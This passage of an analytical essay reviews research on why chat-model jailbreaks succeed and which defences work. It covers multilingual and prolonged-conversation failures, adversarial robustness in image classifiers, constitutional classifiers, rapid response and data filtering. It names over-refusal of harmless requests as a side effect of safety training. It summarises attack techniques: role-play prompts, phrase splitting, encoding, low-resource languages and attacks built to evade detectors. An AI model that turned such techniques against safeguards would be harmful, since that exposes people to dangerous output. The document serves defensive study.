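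Even if the theorem's assumptions hold and a successful prompt exists, attackers may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. A developer could still make jailbreaks too slow or expensive for most attackers to find.

Su and colleagues' argument also does not separate the two mechanisms in *Jailbroken*. They argue that unseen queries give the attacker opportunities, which resembles distribution shift, but they also blame the usual training objective for failing to reconcile harmlessness with helpfulness, which resembles competing objectives. Their formal account makes both mechanisms plausible, but they do not say how much each contributes.

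### The share of jailbreaks that distribution shift explains

None of these studies estimates what proportion of jailbreaks succeed because the prompt is unfamiliar, and their results cannot be combined to produce an estimate. A count of published methods would reflect what researchers like to invent. For instance, Peláez-González and colleagues call adversarial robustness the most studied route to a jailbreak because it builds on earlier work on text classification and computer vision, which is little evidence of what attackers use. A count of successful prompts would depend on which prompts were tested.

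The answer also varies between models. In the main test by Wei and colleagues, the most successful attack on GPT-4, apart from their own combinations of attacks, was the popular role-play prompt, which relies heavily on competing objectives. That prompt never worked on Claude v1.3. The best attacks on Claude, again excluding combinations, split up sensitive phrases (successful on 59% of requests), buried the request among unrelated ones (47%), or encoded it (38%). Wei and colleagues class all three methods under mismatched generalization. Researchers who each tested only one of these models could easily have disagreed about whether competing objectives or unfamiliar prompts were the main problem.

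These proportions probably change over time as well. When developers add a successful attack to their safety training, it becomes more familiar to later models, and attackers have a reason to try others. The models in *Jailbroken*, the study of requests with the same meaning, and the distillation study all date from 2024 or earlier, so even a reliable estimate for them might not hold for the models people use now.

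Many jailbreaks cannot be assigned to a single cause. Suppose a prompt with an unusual format and a false pretext succeeds, but fails if either part is missing. Both parts are necessary, so attributing half of the success to distribution shift would be arbitrary. A better measure is how often a successful attack fails when the researcher restores a familiar form and changes nothing else. The picture experiments on GPT-4o suggest that some attacks can fail very often under this test, but those attacks were selected because they worked well in an unfamiliar form.

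The evidence is strong enough to say that unfamiliarity causes some jailbreaks but does not fully explain all of them. It does not show whether most jailbreaks, or only a few, are failures under distribution shift. This limits the credit due to the 2016 agenda for describing that mechanism, because a developer who had completely solved distribution shift would still have had to deal with competing objectives, and perhaps with optimised strings.

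A better estimate would require a model whose safety-training data are public, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could then compare prompts that put the same pressure on the model's objectives but differ in how closely they resemble those data.

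## Whether robustness to ordinary change brings robustness to attack

The 2021 agenda suggested that robustness to adversaries might bring robustness to rare events, and Hendrycks saw robustness to rare events as a step towards robustness to attack. Researchers can test either claim by comparing whether models that do well on one kind of input also do well on the other, or by training a model to handle one kind and measuring how its performance on the other changes. Training experiments are better evidence, because a model that does well on both kinds may simply be better overall.

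### Safeguards that fail without an attacker

A chat model's safety training can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared "unintentional" failures, where someone asks a harmful question in a language other than English, with "intentional" ones, where they add a jailbreak. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests from English into nine languages. The researchers tested the requests on GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, first alone and then with a popular English role-play jailbreak. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

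| Request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English, plain | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Nine other languages, plain (average) | 10.19% | 5.96% |
| English, with the jailbreak | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| Nine other languages, with the jailbreak (average) | 80.92% | 40.71% |

For plain requests, the failure rate was higher in languages with less web text. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 4.34% of requests in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, but to 14.92% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. In Bengali alone, the rate was 28.25%. In one example, the researchers asked how to hide self-harm. ChatGPT's safeguards worked in English and Chinese, but its replies in Thai and Swahili tended to be unsafe.

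Deng and colleagues explain that the models learned these languages in pretraining, while safety training was mostly in English. This is mismatched generalization without an attacker, and it fits the 2016 agenda's warning about distribution shift better than most jailbreaks do. A Bengali speaker is in much the same position as someone whose accent is rare in a speech recogniser's training data.

However, the rates don't show how often ordinary users get unsafe replies, because 300 of the 315 requests came from a collection that Anthropic made by asking people to provoke a model into harmful output. The translated requests were unintentional attacks only in the sense that they contained no extra trick.

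An attacker can also exploit the weakness by trying one language after another. GPT-4 gave an unsafe reply in at least one of the nine languages to 27.30% of the plain requests. The average rate for a single language was 5.96%, so if failures in different languages had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 42%. It was lower because some requests got unsafe replies in several languages. Even so, an attacker who could choose the language succeeded more than four times as often as a speaker of one typical language from the set.

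Adding the jailbreak made the differences between languages much smaller. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction dominated the model's decision. When they translated the jailbreak too, instead of leaving it in English, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in the languages with the least web text. They suspect that the model understood the translated jailbreak less well, which would mean that an unfamiliar language can weaken an attack as well as a safeguard.

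OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* described another failure that involved no attacker. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might at first direct a user to a suicide hotline, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. If safety training consists mostly of short conversations, a distressed person who keeps talking creates a benign shift from the training data, but an attacker can prolong a conversation on purpose to exploit the same weakness.

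### Safety training in more languages

Deng and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness, which gives a small test of whether preparing a model for ordinary change protects it from attack. They created 50 English examples, about 15 of which dealt with unsafe requests, and translated them into the nine other languages without human translators. They trained ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples.

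The training cut the rate of unsafe replies to plain requests from 10.19% to 3.95%, a reduction of about 61%. With the jailbreak, it cut the rate from 80.92% to 60.00%, or about 26%. The training therefore also helped against attacks, but it removed a much smaller share of the failures.

Covering more languages may not fully explain the drop. Before this training, the model gave unsafe replies to 72.06% of jailbroken requests in English, so closing the gap between English and the other languages could not by itself have brought the average down to 60%. The examples also gave the model more practice at refusing, which could have helped in any language. A cleaner experiment would have trained a second model on 500 examples in English only.

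When the researchers increased the share of unsafe requests in the repair's training examples, the model became safer but scored lower on ordinary reasoning tests. They think the brief refusals in those examples may have contributed to the lower scores.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, ten languages and two attacks. The first attack rewrites a request in formal logic, and the second is a prompt that other researchers had optimised against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to 200 harmful requests, with English first and Bengali second.

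| Model | Plain request | Formal logic | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 / 8.0 | 61.0 / 63.0 | 15.0 / 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 / 1.5 | 6.0 / 8.5 | 0.0 / 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 / 44.5 | 80.0 / 50.5 | 99.0 / 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 / 15.5 | 59.5 / 55.5 | 99.5 / 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 / 54.0 | 74.0 / 30.5 | 94.5 / 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 / 38.0 | 66.5 / 44.5 | 47.5 / 87.5 |

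The effect of language depends on the attack. For GPT-4o, the logic attack mattered far more than the language. The difference between 4% and 8% on plain requests is only eight requests out of 200, while the attack raised both rates above 60%. But the optimised prompt succeeded on 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali.

Qwen2.5 14B shows most clearly that ordinary reliability does not guarantee resistance to attack. It had the lowest rate of unsafe replies to plain English requests of any model in the study, yet it gave unsafe replies to 199 of the 200 requests when they came with the optimised prompt.

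In Bengali, the logic attack reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe replies from 54% to 30.5%. Atil and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely: models were generally safer in languages with plenty of training data when the request was plain, but often more vulnerable in those languages under attack. They suggest that a model can interpret the unusual prompt better in a language with more training data. They also count only unsafe replies and leave out invalid ones, so a model that misreads the prompt and gives an invalid reply looks safe. This probably explains some of the apparent resistance to attack in Bengali and Telugu.

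Resistance to attack may fail under an ordinary change, such as a change of language. The optimised prompt never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English, where the model often seemed to recognise the trick. With the same prompt, 44% of its replies in Turkish, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili were unsafe, although no more than 6% of its replies to plain requests in those languages were. Scarce training data cannot be the full explanation, because Chinese has plenty. A developer who tested plain requests in all three languages but attacks only in English would have missed the problem.

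Software that screens prompts for jailbreaks has similar trouble with languages. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) reports that the boundary between harmless prompts and jailbreaks is often more ambiguous in languages with little data. It trains a detector to recognise the intention behind a prompt in any language, using 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks in 11 languages. The paper treats robustness to language as part of defending against attackers.

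### Defences tested with and without an attack

Atil and colleagues also tested a defence that uses the prompt to encourage the model to check its answer for harm. On GPT-4o in English, this reduced unsafe replies under the logic attack from 61% to 20% and eliminated unsafe replies to plain requests. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced unsafe replies under the logic attack from 80% to 67% but increased those to plain requests from 11.5% to 27.5%. The researchers think the smaller model was worse at following the extra instructions. So a defence can make an attack less successful while making ordinary failures more common.

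Their other defence was a separate classifier that labels the model's replies as safe or unsafe. They trained it only on Qwen2.5 7B's replies to plain requests. The best versions had F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.89 on replies to the two attacks across all six models, but the best score on the other five models' replies to plain requests was only 0.68.

The classifier appears to transfer better to attacks than to an ordinary change of model, partly because the F1 score depends on how common unsafe replies are. They are rare among replies to plain requests, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the false-alarm rate is modest. On these requests, one version of the classifier caught 89% of unsafe replies, but only 55% of its alarms were correct. The attacks also targeted the chat model, not the classifier, so the experiment does not test whether an attacker who knew about the classifier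 could make a harmful reply look harmless.

### Noise and adversarial images

Experiments on image classifiers are more controlled, because the right answer does not depend on a developer's policy. Before the two claims about transfer appeared in the 2021 agenda, Carlini had co-written two relevant papers, which suggest different conclusions.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors on randomly corrupted pictures and errors on adversarial inputs have a common source. Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in a picture, and a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

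d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical noisy copy lies about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 from the original. An attacker can therefore find an error more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy.

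Ford and colleagues found that several real neural networks came close to the formula, even though their boundaries are not flat. They also applied a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy pictures wrong, and μ is under half, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). Developers therefore cannot make noisy pictures safe from small adversarial changes without making random errors extremely rare.

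In the paper's training experiments, robustness to ordinary change and robustness to attack mostly improved together. The researchers trained some classifiers on noisy pictures and took others already trained on adversarial inputs, then tested them on 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Both kinds of training improved the overall score, and training on noise also gave some protection against attack. But adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe change in contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and both kinds of training made the classifiers worse at handling fog. Another exception was a classifier of handwritten digits that had become more resistant to small adversarial changes but no better at handling noise.

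Several published defences that attackers had already broken also failed to improve accuracy under noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommended testing defences on randomly corrupted inputs, which is much easier than searching for the worst input. Failing this test is a reason to doubt a defence, but passing it does not show that the defence will stop an attacker.

The geometry applies only imperfectly to chat models, because it depends on changes being small and measurable, but someone writing a jailbreak may change the whole prompt.

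### Natural changes in photographs

Computer-generated noise is a convenient but possibly poor substitute for ordinary change. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers that sorted pictures into categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They tested them in 213 conditions, some of which used unmodified photographs that other researchers had collected in new ways.

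Better classifiers usually do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from general accuracy. They used 78 ordinary classifiers to estimate β(a), the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from a classifier with accuracy a on the standard test. A classifier's "effective robustness" is how far it exceeds that expectation:

ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard test).

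Suppose ordinary classifiers that get 80% on the standard test usually get 68% on the new photographs. A classifier that gets 80% on the standard test and 70% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of two percentage points. One that gets 90% and 72% might have none, despite its higher accuracy on the new photographs.

The researchers used this measure on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to resemble the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruption and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attack, so resistance to attack was almost no help in predicting how well a classifier would handle new photographs.

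Other natural changes gave more encouraging results. On small differences between neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained on adversarial inputs exceeded their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on two data sets. This makes sense because neighbouring frames look nearly alike, as do a picture and its adversarial copy. But the training also lowered general accuracy. For a common type of network, average accuracy on the hardest frames in the two data sets was 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than without the training. One adversarially trained classifier did beat its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points, on pictures of sculptures, paintings and similar renditions.

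Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and it did not always help. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Ford and colleagues' results are compatible with these. They studied noise and other artificial corruption, which often resembles the small changes that attackers make. The 2021 agenda's rare events, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt, are more like the natural changes that Taori and colleagues studied, and the case that robustness to such changes brings robustness to attack is weaker.

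### How resisting attacks can make ordinary change harder

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains why training a classifier to resist attacks can make it worse at handling natural change. The paper distinguishes core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which tend to accompany it. In a picture of a waterbird, the bird is a core feature and the water behind it is a spurious one.

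They start with a simple model that predicts a number y by multiplying each feature in x by a weight in θ and adding up the results, written ⟨x, θ⟩. An attacker may change x by δ, as long as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The worst squared error the attacker can cause is

(|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Training against the attacker therefore penalises the size of the weights, as measured by ‖θ‖_q.

Suppose four features carry the same information in the training data, but only one is core. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature has ‖θ‖₂ = 1. A model that puts a weight of ¼ on each of the four makes the same predictions but has ‖θ‖₂ = ½. An attacker whose change is limited under the p = 2 measure can do only half as much damage to the second model, so training favours it. But three quarters of the second model's weight is on spurious features, and its predictions will suffer if those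 features stop accompanying the right answer.

The result depends on the limits on the attacker. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the attack's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models. Spreading the weights then gives no protection unless the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones.

Moayeri and colleagues then used five sets of images to examine 20 classifiers trained against attacks. These classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, as the theory predicts. The study also found that relying on spurious features could make a classifier more resistant to attack, as long as those features still accompanied the right answer when the classifier was in use. Some researchers had previously blamed adversarial weaknesses on such features.

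Chat models might make a similar mistake if their safety training teaches them to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak. The format of a prompt would then correspond to the water behind the bird. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request written in a role-play format, which is consistent with this, but no one has shown that it did so for the reason Moayeri and colleagues describe.

### Correlations in language models

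Surveys of robustness in language models tend to treat ordinary change and attack as separate problems. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) puts deliberately manipulated prompts in one category and unexpected real-world uses in another. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) says that robustness is "not a monolithic property" and warns that its dimensions may conflict.

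Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured the relationship between the two kinds of robustness in three open models. Their adversarial tests used misspellings, synonyms and reworded instructions to make the models misjudge sentences. Their tests of benign shift used product reviews and medical cases, which they assumed to be unlike the models' training data. They also tried two methods for improving robustness. One has the model look for suspicious parts of the text and clean them up, and the other has it rewrite unfamiliar text to resemble familiar examples.

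The cleaning method was designed for attacks, but on Llama 2 13B it lowered accuracy on one of the adversarial tests from 77.4% to 58.3% and raised it on product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. On Mixtral, a larger model, it raised accuracy from 80.2% to 85.5% on the adversarial test and from 80.7% to 84.7% on the reviews. Rewriting, which was designed for unfamiliar text, raised Mixtral's accuracy on the reviews but lowered it to 69.2% on the same adversarial test.

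The overall correlation between robustness to ordinary change and robustness to attack was roughly zero for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral. Each correlation compares only three or four versions of one model on a few tests, so a single bad result can reverse its direction. Yang and colleagues do not regard their findings as definite, and the study gives little reason to expect a general relationship, positive or negative. It also provides almost no evidence about jailbreaks, because its attacks aimed to cause wrong labels rather than forbidden answers.

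*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, used a larger collection of models to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. It combined the models' scores on ordinary tests into one measure of capability and compared it with their scores on safety tests. Many of the safety scores rose with capability, including scores on older adversarial language tests, which use tricky or altered sentences. Resistance to jailbreaks did not follow capability in the same way, so a model can get better at understanding difficult sentences without becoming harder to jailbreak.

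### Model size and reasoning

A larger model may be safer on one kind of input and less safe on another. Across ten languages, with and without attacks, Atil and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was safer overall than the 8B version (p = 0.04), while the two sizes of Qwen2.5 did not differ significantly (p = 0.31). But the difference between the Llama models varied widely by language and type of prompt. With the optimised prompt, the 70B version gave about half as many unsafe replies as the 8B version in English, but more in Bengali. With plain requests, it was safer in Bengali but less safe in English.

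Experiments that gave models more time to reason provide better evidence that an ability developed for other purposes can help against attackers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let the company's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation on each answer. For many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as computation increased, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks.

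However, more reasoning was less effective where the rules about which requests to refuse left room for interpretation. The experiment also did not measure whether the same amount of extra reasoning made models more robust to ordinary change, so it cannot show that the two kinds of robustness improve together.

### Transfer in each direction

The evidence gives limited support to the idea that preparing for ordinary change protects against attack. Such preparation helps most when it closes a gap that an attacker would otherwise exploit, such as a language that safety training barely covers. For image classifiers, Ford and colleagues' theorem gives a stronger reason to remove random errors, because an attacker can find inputs near them. But a chat model can fail rarely in ordinary use and almost always under attack, as Qwen2.5 14B did on plain English requests.

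The 2021 agenda suggests that preparing for adversaries also protects against rare events, but this has less support. Adversarial training helps image classifiers with noise and with neighbouring video frames, but it has little connection with how they handle most new photographs, and it can make them rely more on backgrounds. None of the chat-model studies trained a model only on jailbreaks and then measured its replies to plain requests in unfamiliar languages or long conversations. The suggestion is therefore mostly untested for chat models, and the mixed image results are a reason not to assume it holds.

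## Which of the proposed remedies protect chat models today

Developers now protect chat models by combining safety training on many kinds of attack with classifiers that screen prompts and answers, checks on suspicious accounts, and quick repairs when someone finds a new jailbreak. The 2016 agenda's statistical methods seem to play little part in this. Its simpler advice to train on varied data is closer to current practice, and the 2021 agenda's proposals on attackers and misuse are closer still.

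### Statistical remedies from the 2016 agenda

Importance weighting gives a training example more influence if inputs like it are more common in use than in training. Suppose a certain style of prompt makes up 1 in 100,000 safety-training examples and 1 in 10 attacks. Each example in that style gets a weight of

p*(x)/p₀(x) = 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000.

A training set of a million examples would contain ten in this style, which would carry a tenth of the total weight. The model could memorise them without learning to recognise the style. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. If the other examples each have a weight of about 0.9, the effective sample size is only about 1,000.

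A new jailbreak may well use a style that is absent from the training set. That style has p₀(x) = 0, so it gets no weight. The developer would also have to know how common each style will be among future attacks, and attackers change styles when one stops working. Writing new training examples is more practical than reweighting old ones.

Amodei and colleagues saw the problem with weights and suggested partially specified models, in which the developer makes assumptions about only part of the process that produces the data. Their example is a linear rule, y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, where the noise v averages zero for every x. If y is a taxi fare and x is the length of the trip, someone who learns the price per kilometre from short trips can predict the fares for long ones. The form of the noise and the mix of short and long trips don't matter, as long as the same rule covers all the trips.

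Safety training teaches models to decline harmful requests. That rule applies to every style of prompt, but a model can follow it only when it recognises the harm, and it often fails to do so when the style is unfamiliar.

The agenda also proposed estimating a model's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers. This can work if the developer assumes that certain errors are independent. Suppose three classifiers label prompts as safe or unsafe, each is wrong at the same rate e, and their errors are independent. Any two of them disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens at the rate

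d = 2e(1 − e).

If each pair of classifiers disagrees on 18% of prompts, and the classifiers are right more often than not, the developer can calculate without any labelled prompts that their error rate, e, is 10%.

An attacker can easily violate the independence assumption. A prompt that fools one classifier may also fool the other two. All three would then agree, and the estimated error would fall as the real error rises. The method also needs a sample of the new data, so it cannot measure the effect of an attack that nobody has tried yet. It could still be useful for benign distribution shift, such as a sudden increase in prompts in a new language.

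### Training on varied attacks

The advice to train on several distributions was less elegant but has held up better. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues reported that one of them had found it helped speech recognisers cope with new conditions. They also recommended that developers then stress-test the model on data substantially different from all of its training distributions.

OpenAI now does something similar with jailbreaks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents the safety tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September 2026. Automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red, wrote jailbreaks that had to get past earlier GPT models. In each test on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so the results give some evidence of how the model handles attacks it had not trained on.

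This is also close to the broader adversarial training that Hendrycks and colleagues recommended. They suggested better training methods and more simulated data. At the time, progress was slow even against input changes too small for people to notice.

In August 2021, a month before the agenda appeared, Steinhardt's research group started a contest to forecast progress on four machine-learning benchmarks. He reviewed the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13%, but it reached about 50%. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which measured robustness to small changes in pictures. Forecasters expected a best score of about 70% on it, and the actual best was about 67%.

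Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. One year of results on small images is weak evidence about chat models, but it was an early sign that robustness would not automatically improve as fast as capabilities. It also makes the 2021 agenda's expectation of reliable progress on adversarial robustness look a little optimistic, at least for the near term.

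Recent results for chat models are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI explains that it built its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it.

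OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that could read its answers and change their approach over several messages. If an attacker had n attempts, Astra passed only if it never gave harmful help in any of them. This test is much closer to measuring worst-case risk than an average refusal rate is. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those it used in training.

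Measured resistance to prompt injection depends partly on the attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, but OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train Astra. Gray Swan, an outside company, tried 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests count attempts differently, so the change of attacker doesn't fully explain the gap between the attackers' success rates of 0.21% in OpenAI's tests and 8.5% in Gray Swan's. Both show a large improvement, but Gray Swan's results also show that attackers can still get through.

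Training a model to resist attacks could make it refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer legitimate ones. The company chose the requests and the standard for judging the answers, so outside confirmation would be useful.

### Caution on unfamiliar prompts

The 2016 agenda's advice to be cautious on unfamiliar input is easier for a chat model to follow than for a moving robot, because the model can decline or ask the user to explain. But most strange prompts are harmless, and a model that refused all of them would be useless to many people who write in less common languages or paste in odd file formats.

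In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a detector of unusual prompts for open models and trained it without any jailbreaks. A chat model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each producing a new internal representation. The detector records how the prompt's nearest neighbours among a fixed set of harmless prompts change from layer to layer. It learns how these neighbours usually change for harmless prompts and flags prompts that deviate from that pattern.

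On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to bake a bomb-shaped cake. This supports the 2016 agenda's hope, but Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to start out near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. A jailbreak can therefore look fairly ordinary at any one layer, even though its path through the model is unusual.

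A false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for a public service. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are jailbreaks. The detector would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 530 would be correct. The detector's test set contained equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which hides this problem.

They also tested the detectors against attackers who knew how each one worked. One earlier detector looks for internal activity like that which accompanies a refusal. Against it, 78% of attacks on Llama 2 and 90% of those on Vicuna 7B, another small open model, obtained the forbidden output undetected. The new detector caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it on Vicuna. That is much better, but its inventors designed those attacks, and someone with more time or a different idea might evade it more often.

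### Classifiers for prompts and answers

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted anomaly detectors that could catch misuse, switch the system to a safe fallback and alert a person. They stressed that false alarms must be rare, or operators would stop paying attention. They also admitted that the research had far to go, since image detectors could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual unless they had seen it before.

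Anthropic's system has a similar purpose but looks for forbidden content instead of unusual input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company writes a "constitution", a document listing harmful and acceptable kinds of content. A language model generates many examples of each, and the company trains classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, the company can revise the document and generate new examples.

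One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the chat model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Checking the answer helps against a wide range of jailbreaks because the output classifier can recognise, for example, plain instructions for making a weapon even when a strange prompt has got past the chat model's safety training. The output classifier also doesn't have to follow the user's instructions, so it largely avoids the conflict between helpfulness and safety. The input classifier is partly meant to block prompts that would make the model disguise its answer.

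In more than 3,000 hours of testing on an early version, no attacker found a universal jailbreak that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak is one that works across most of the forbidden requests. A later version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both increases are modest, but the first still means 3,800 more refusals per million ordinary requests.

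*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor designed to wrongly refuse fewer requests and use less computing power. The system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless when its meaning depends on a code set up earlier. Lightweight classifiers screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to classifiers that need more computing power. The system also checks the chat model's internal activity, which takes little extra computing because the model already produces it. With these changes, the system wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran the more demanding classifier on every conversation.

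Among current defences, these classifiers are perhaps the best evidence that the 2021 agenda was right to take an interest in monitoring, though the agenda proposed anomaly detection instead. An anomaly detector might catch a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of. A content classifier can catch familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, but it offers little protection against kinds of harm that its constitution does not mention.

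### Account checks and limits on queries

Hendrycks and colleagues were more hopeful about defending systems that attackers can rarely query, but anyone with an account can query a public chat model repeatedly. Developers can still limit particular users and model abilities.

OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. For these users, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring systems use more context to catch misuse spread over several conversations. At launch, OpenAI offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

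This remedy uses information that safety training alone cannot provide. The same question about a software flaw may come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it, and the wording may not reveal which. But an attacker can open a new account, and a legitimate user can look suspicious. OpenAI expected the safeguards to disrupt users' work more at first than it ultimately wanted, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious connection to security.

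### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

Developers have adopted a slower version of the 2021 agenda's idea of defences that change during use. When people or automated tests find a new jailbreak, the company updates its safeguards.

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether a developer could generalise from one example of each new attack. The best method generated similar jailbreaks from the example and trained an input classifier on them. It cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on variations of them. Both reductions are large, but the defence works best on attacks that resemble the example, which is a familiar consequence of distribution shift.

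The method also depends on the developer finding the jailbreak before someone does serious harm with it. Relying on this may be reasonable for insults or spam, where one bad answer does little damage and the attacker needs many. *Rapid Response* concedes that the method may be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm. An attacker seeking such an answer also has good reason to keep the jailbreak secret.

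OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock for Astra. The company also retries jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on new versions, because an update that closes one gap might reopen another. Hendrycks and colleagues probably had a more automatic defence in mind, but they were right that a fixed one would not be enough.

### Removing dangerous abilities

All of these measures leave the chat model able to produce the forbidden answer. Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed training methods that would prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, or make it forget one. If these methods work completely, a jailbreak that defeats the safety training still gives the attacker nothing useful.

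Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes early evidence that removing some harmful sources can do this while preserving useful skills. The institute adds that it is still unclear how precise or effective the technique can be in practice.

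Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. UK AISI explains that these users can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse and switch off any classifiers, and that the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. Rapid response and account checks don't help in this case, so it is important that the model never learned the dangerous material.

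For other systems, the main drawback of removing dangerous abilities is that many of them are also useful. A model that can't find software flaws is no use to the people who fix them, which is why OpenAI restricts access to Astra's abilities instead of removing them. A model with web access may also be able to look up what its developers left out. UK AISI found that models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases without being told which ones to use.

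### How hard it is to jailbreak a model in 2026

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards. The effort needed to break a system had changed much more than the outcome. In two tests of requests related to biological weapons, held six months apart, an expert broke one system in ten minutes with a publicly known method but needed more than seven hours to develop a new method for the other.

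Those times are how long specialists needed. OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. The testers could also have individual protections switched off to look for weaknesses in the rest. An outsider would probably need longer, but many outsiders can search at the same time.

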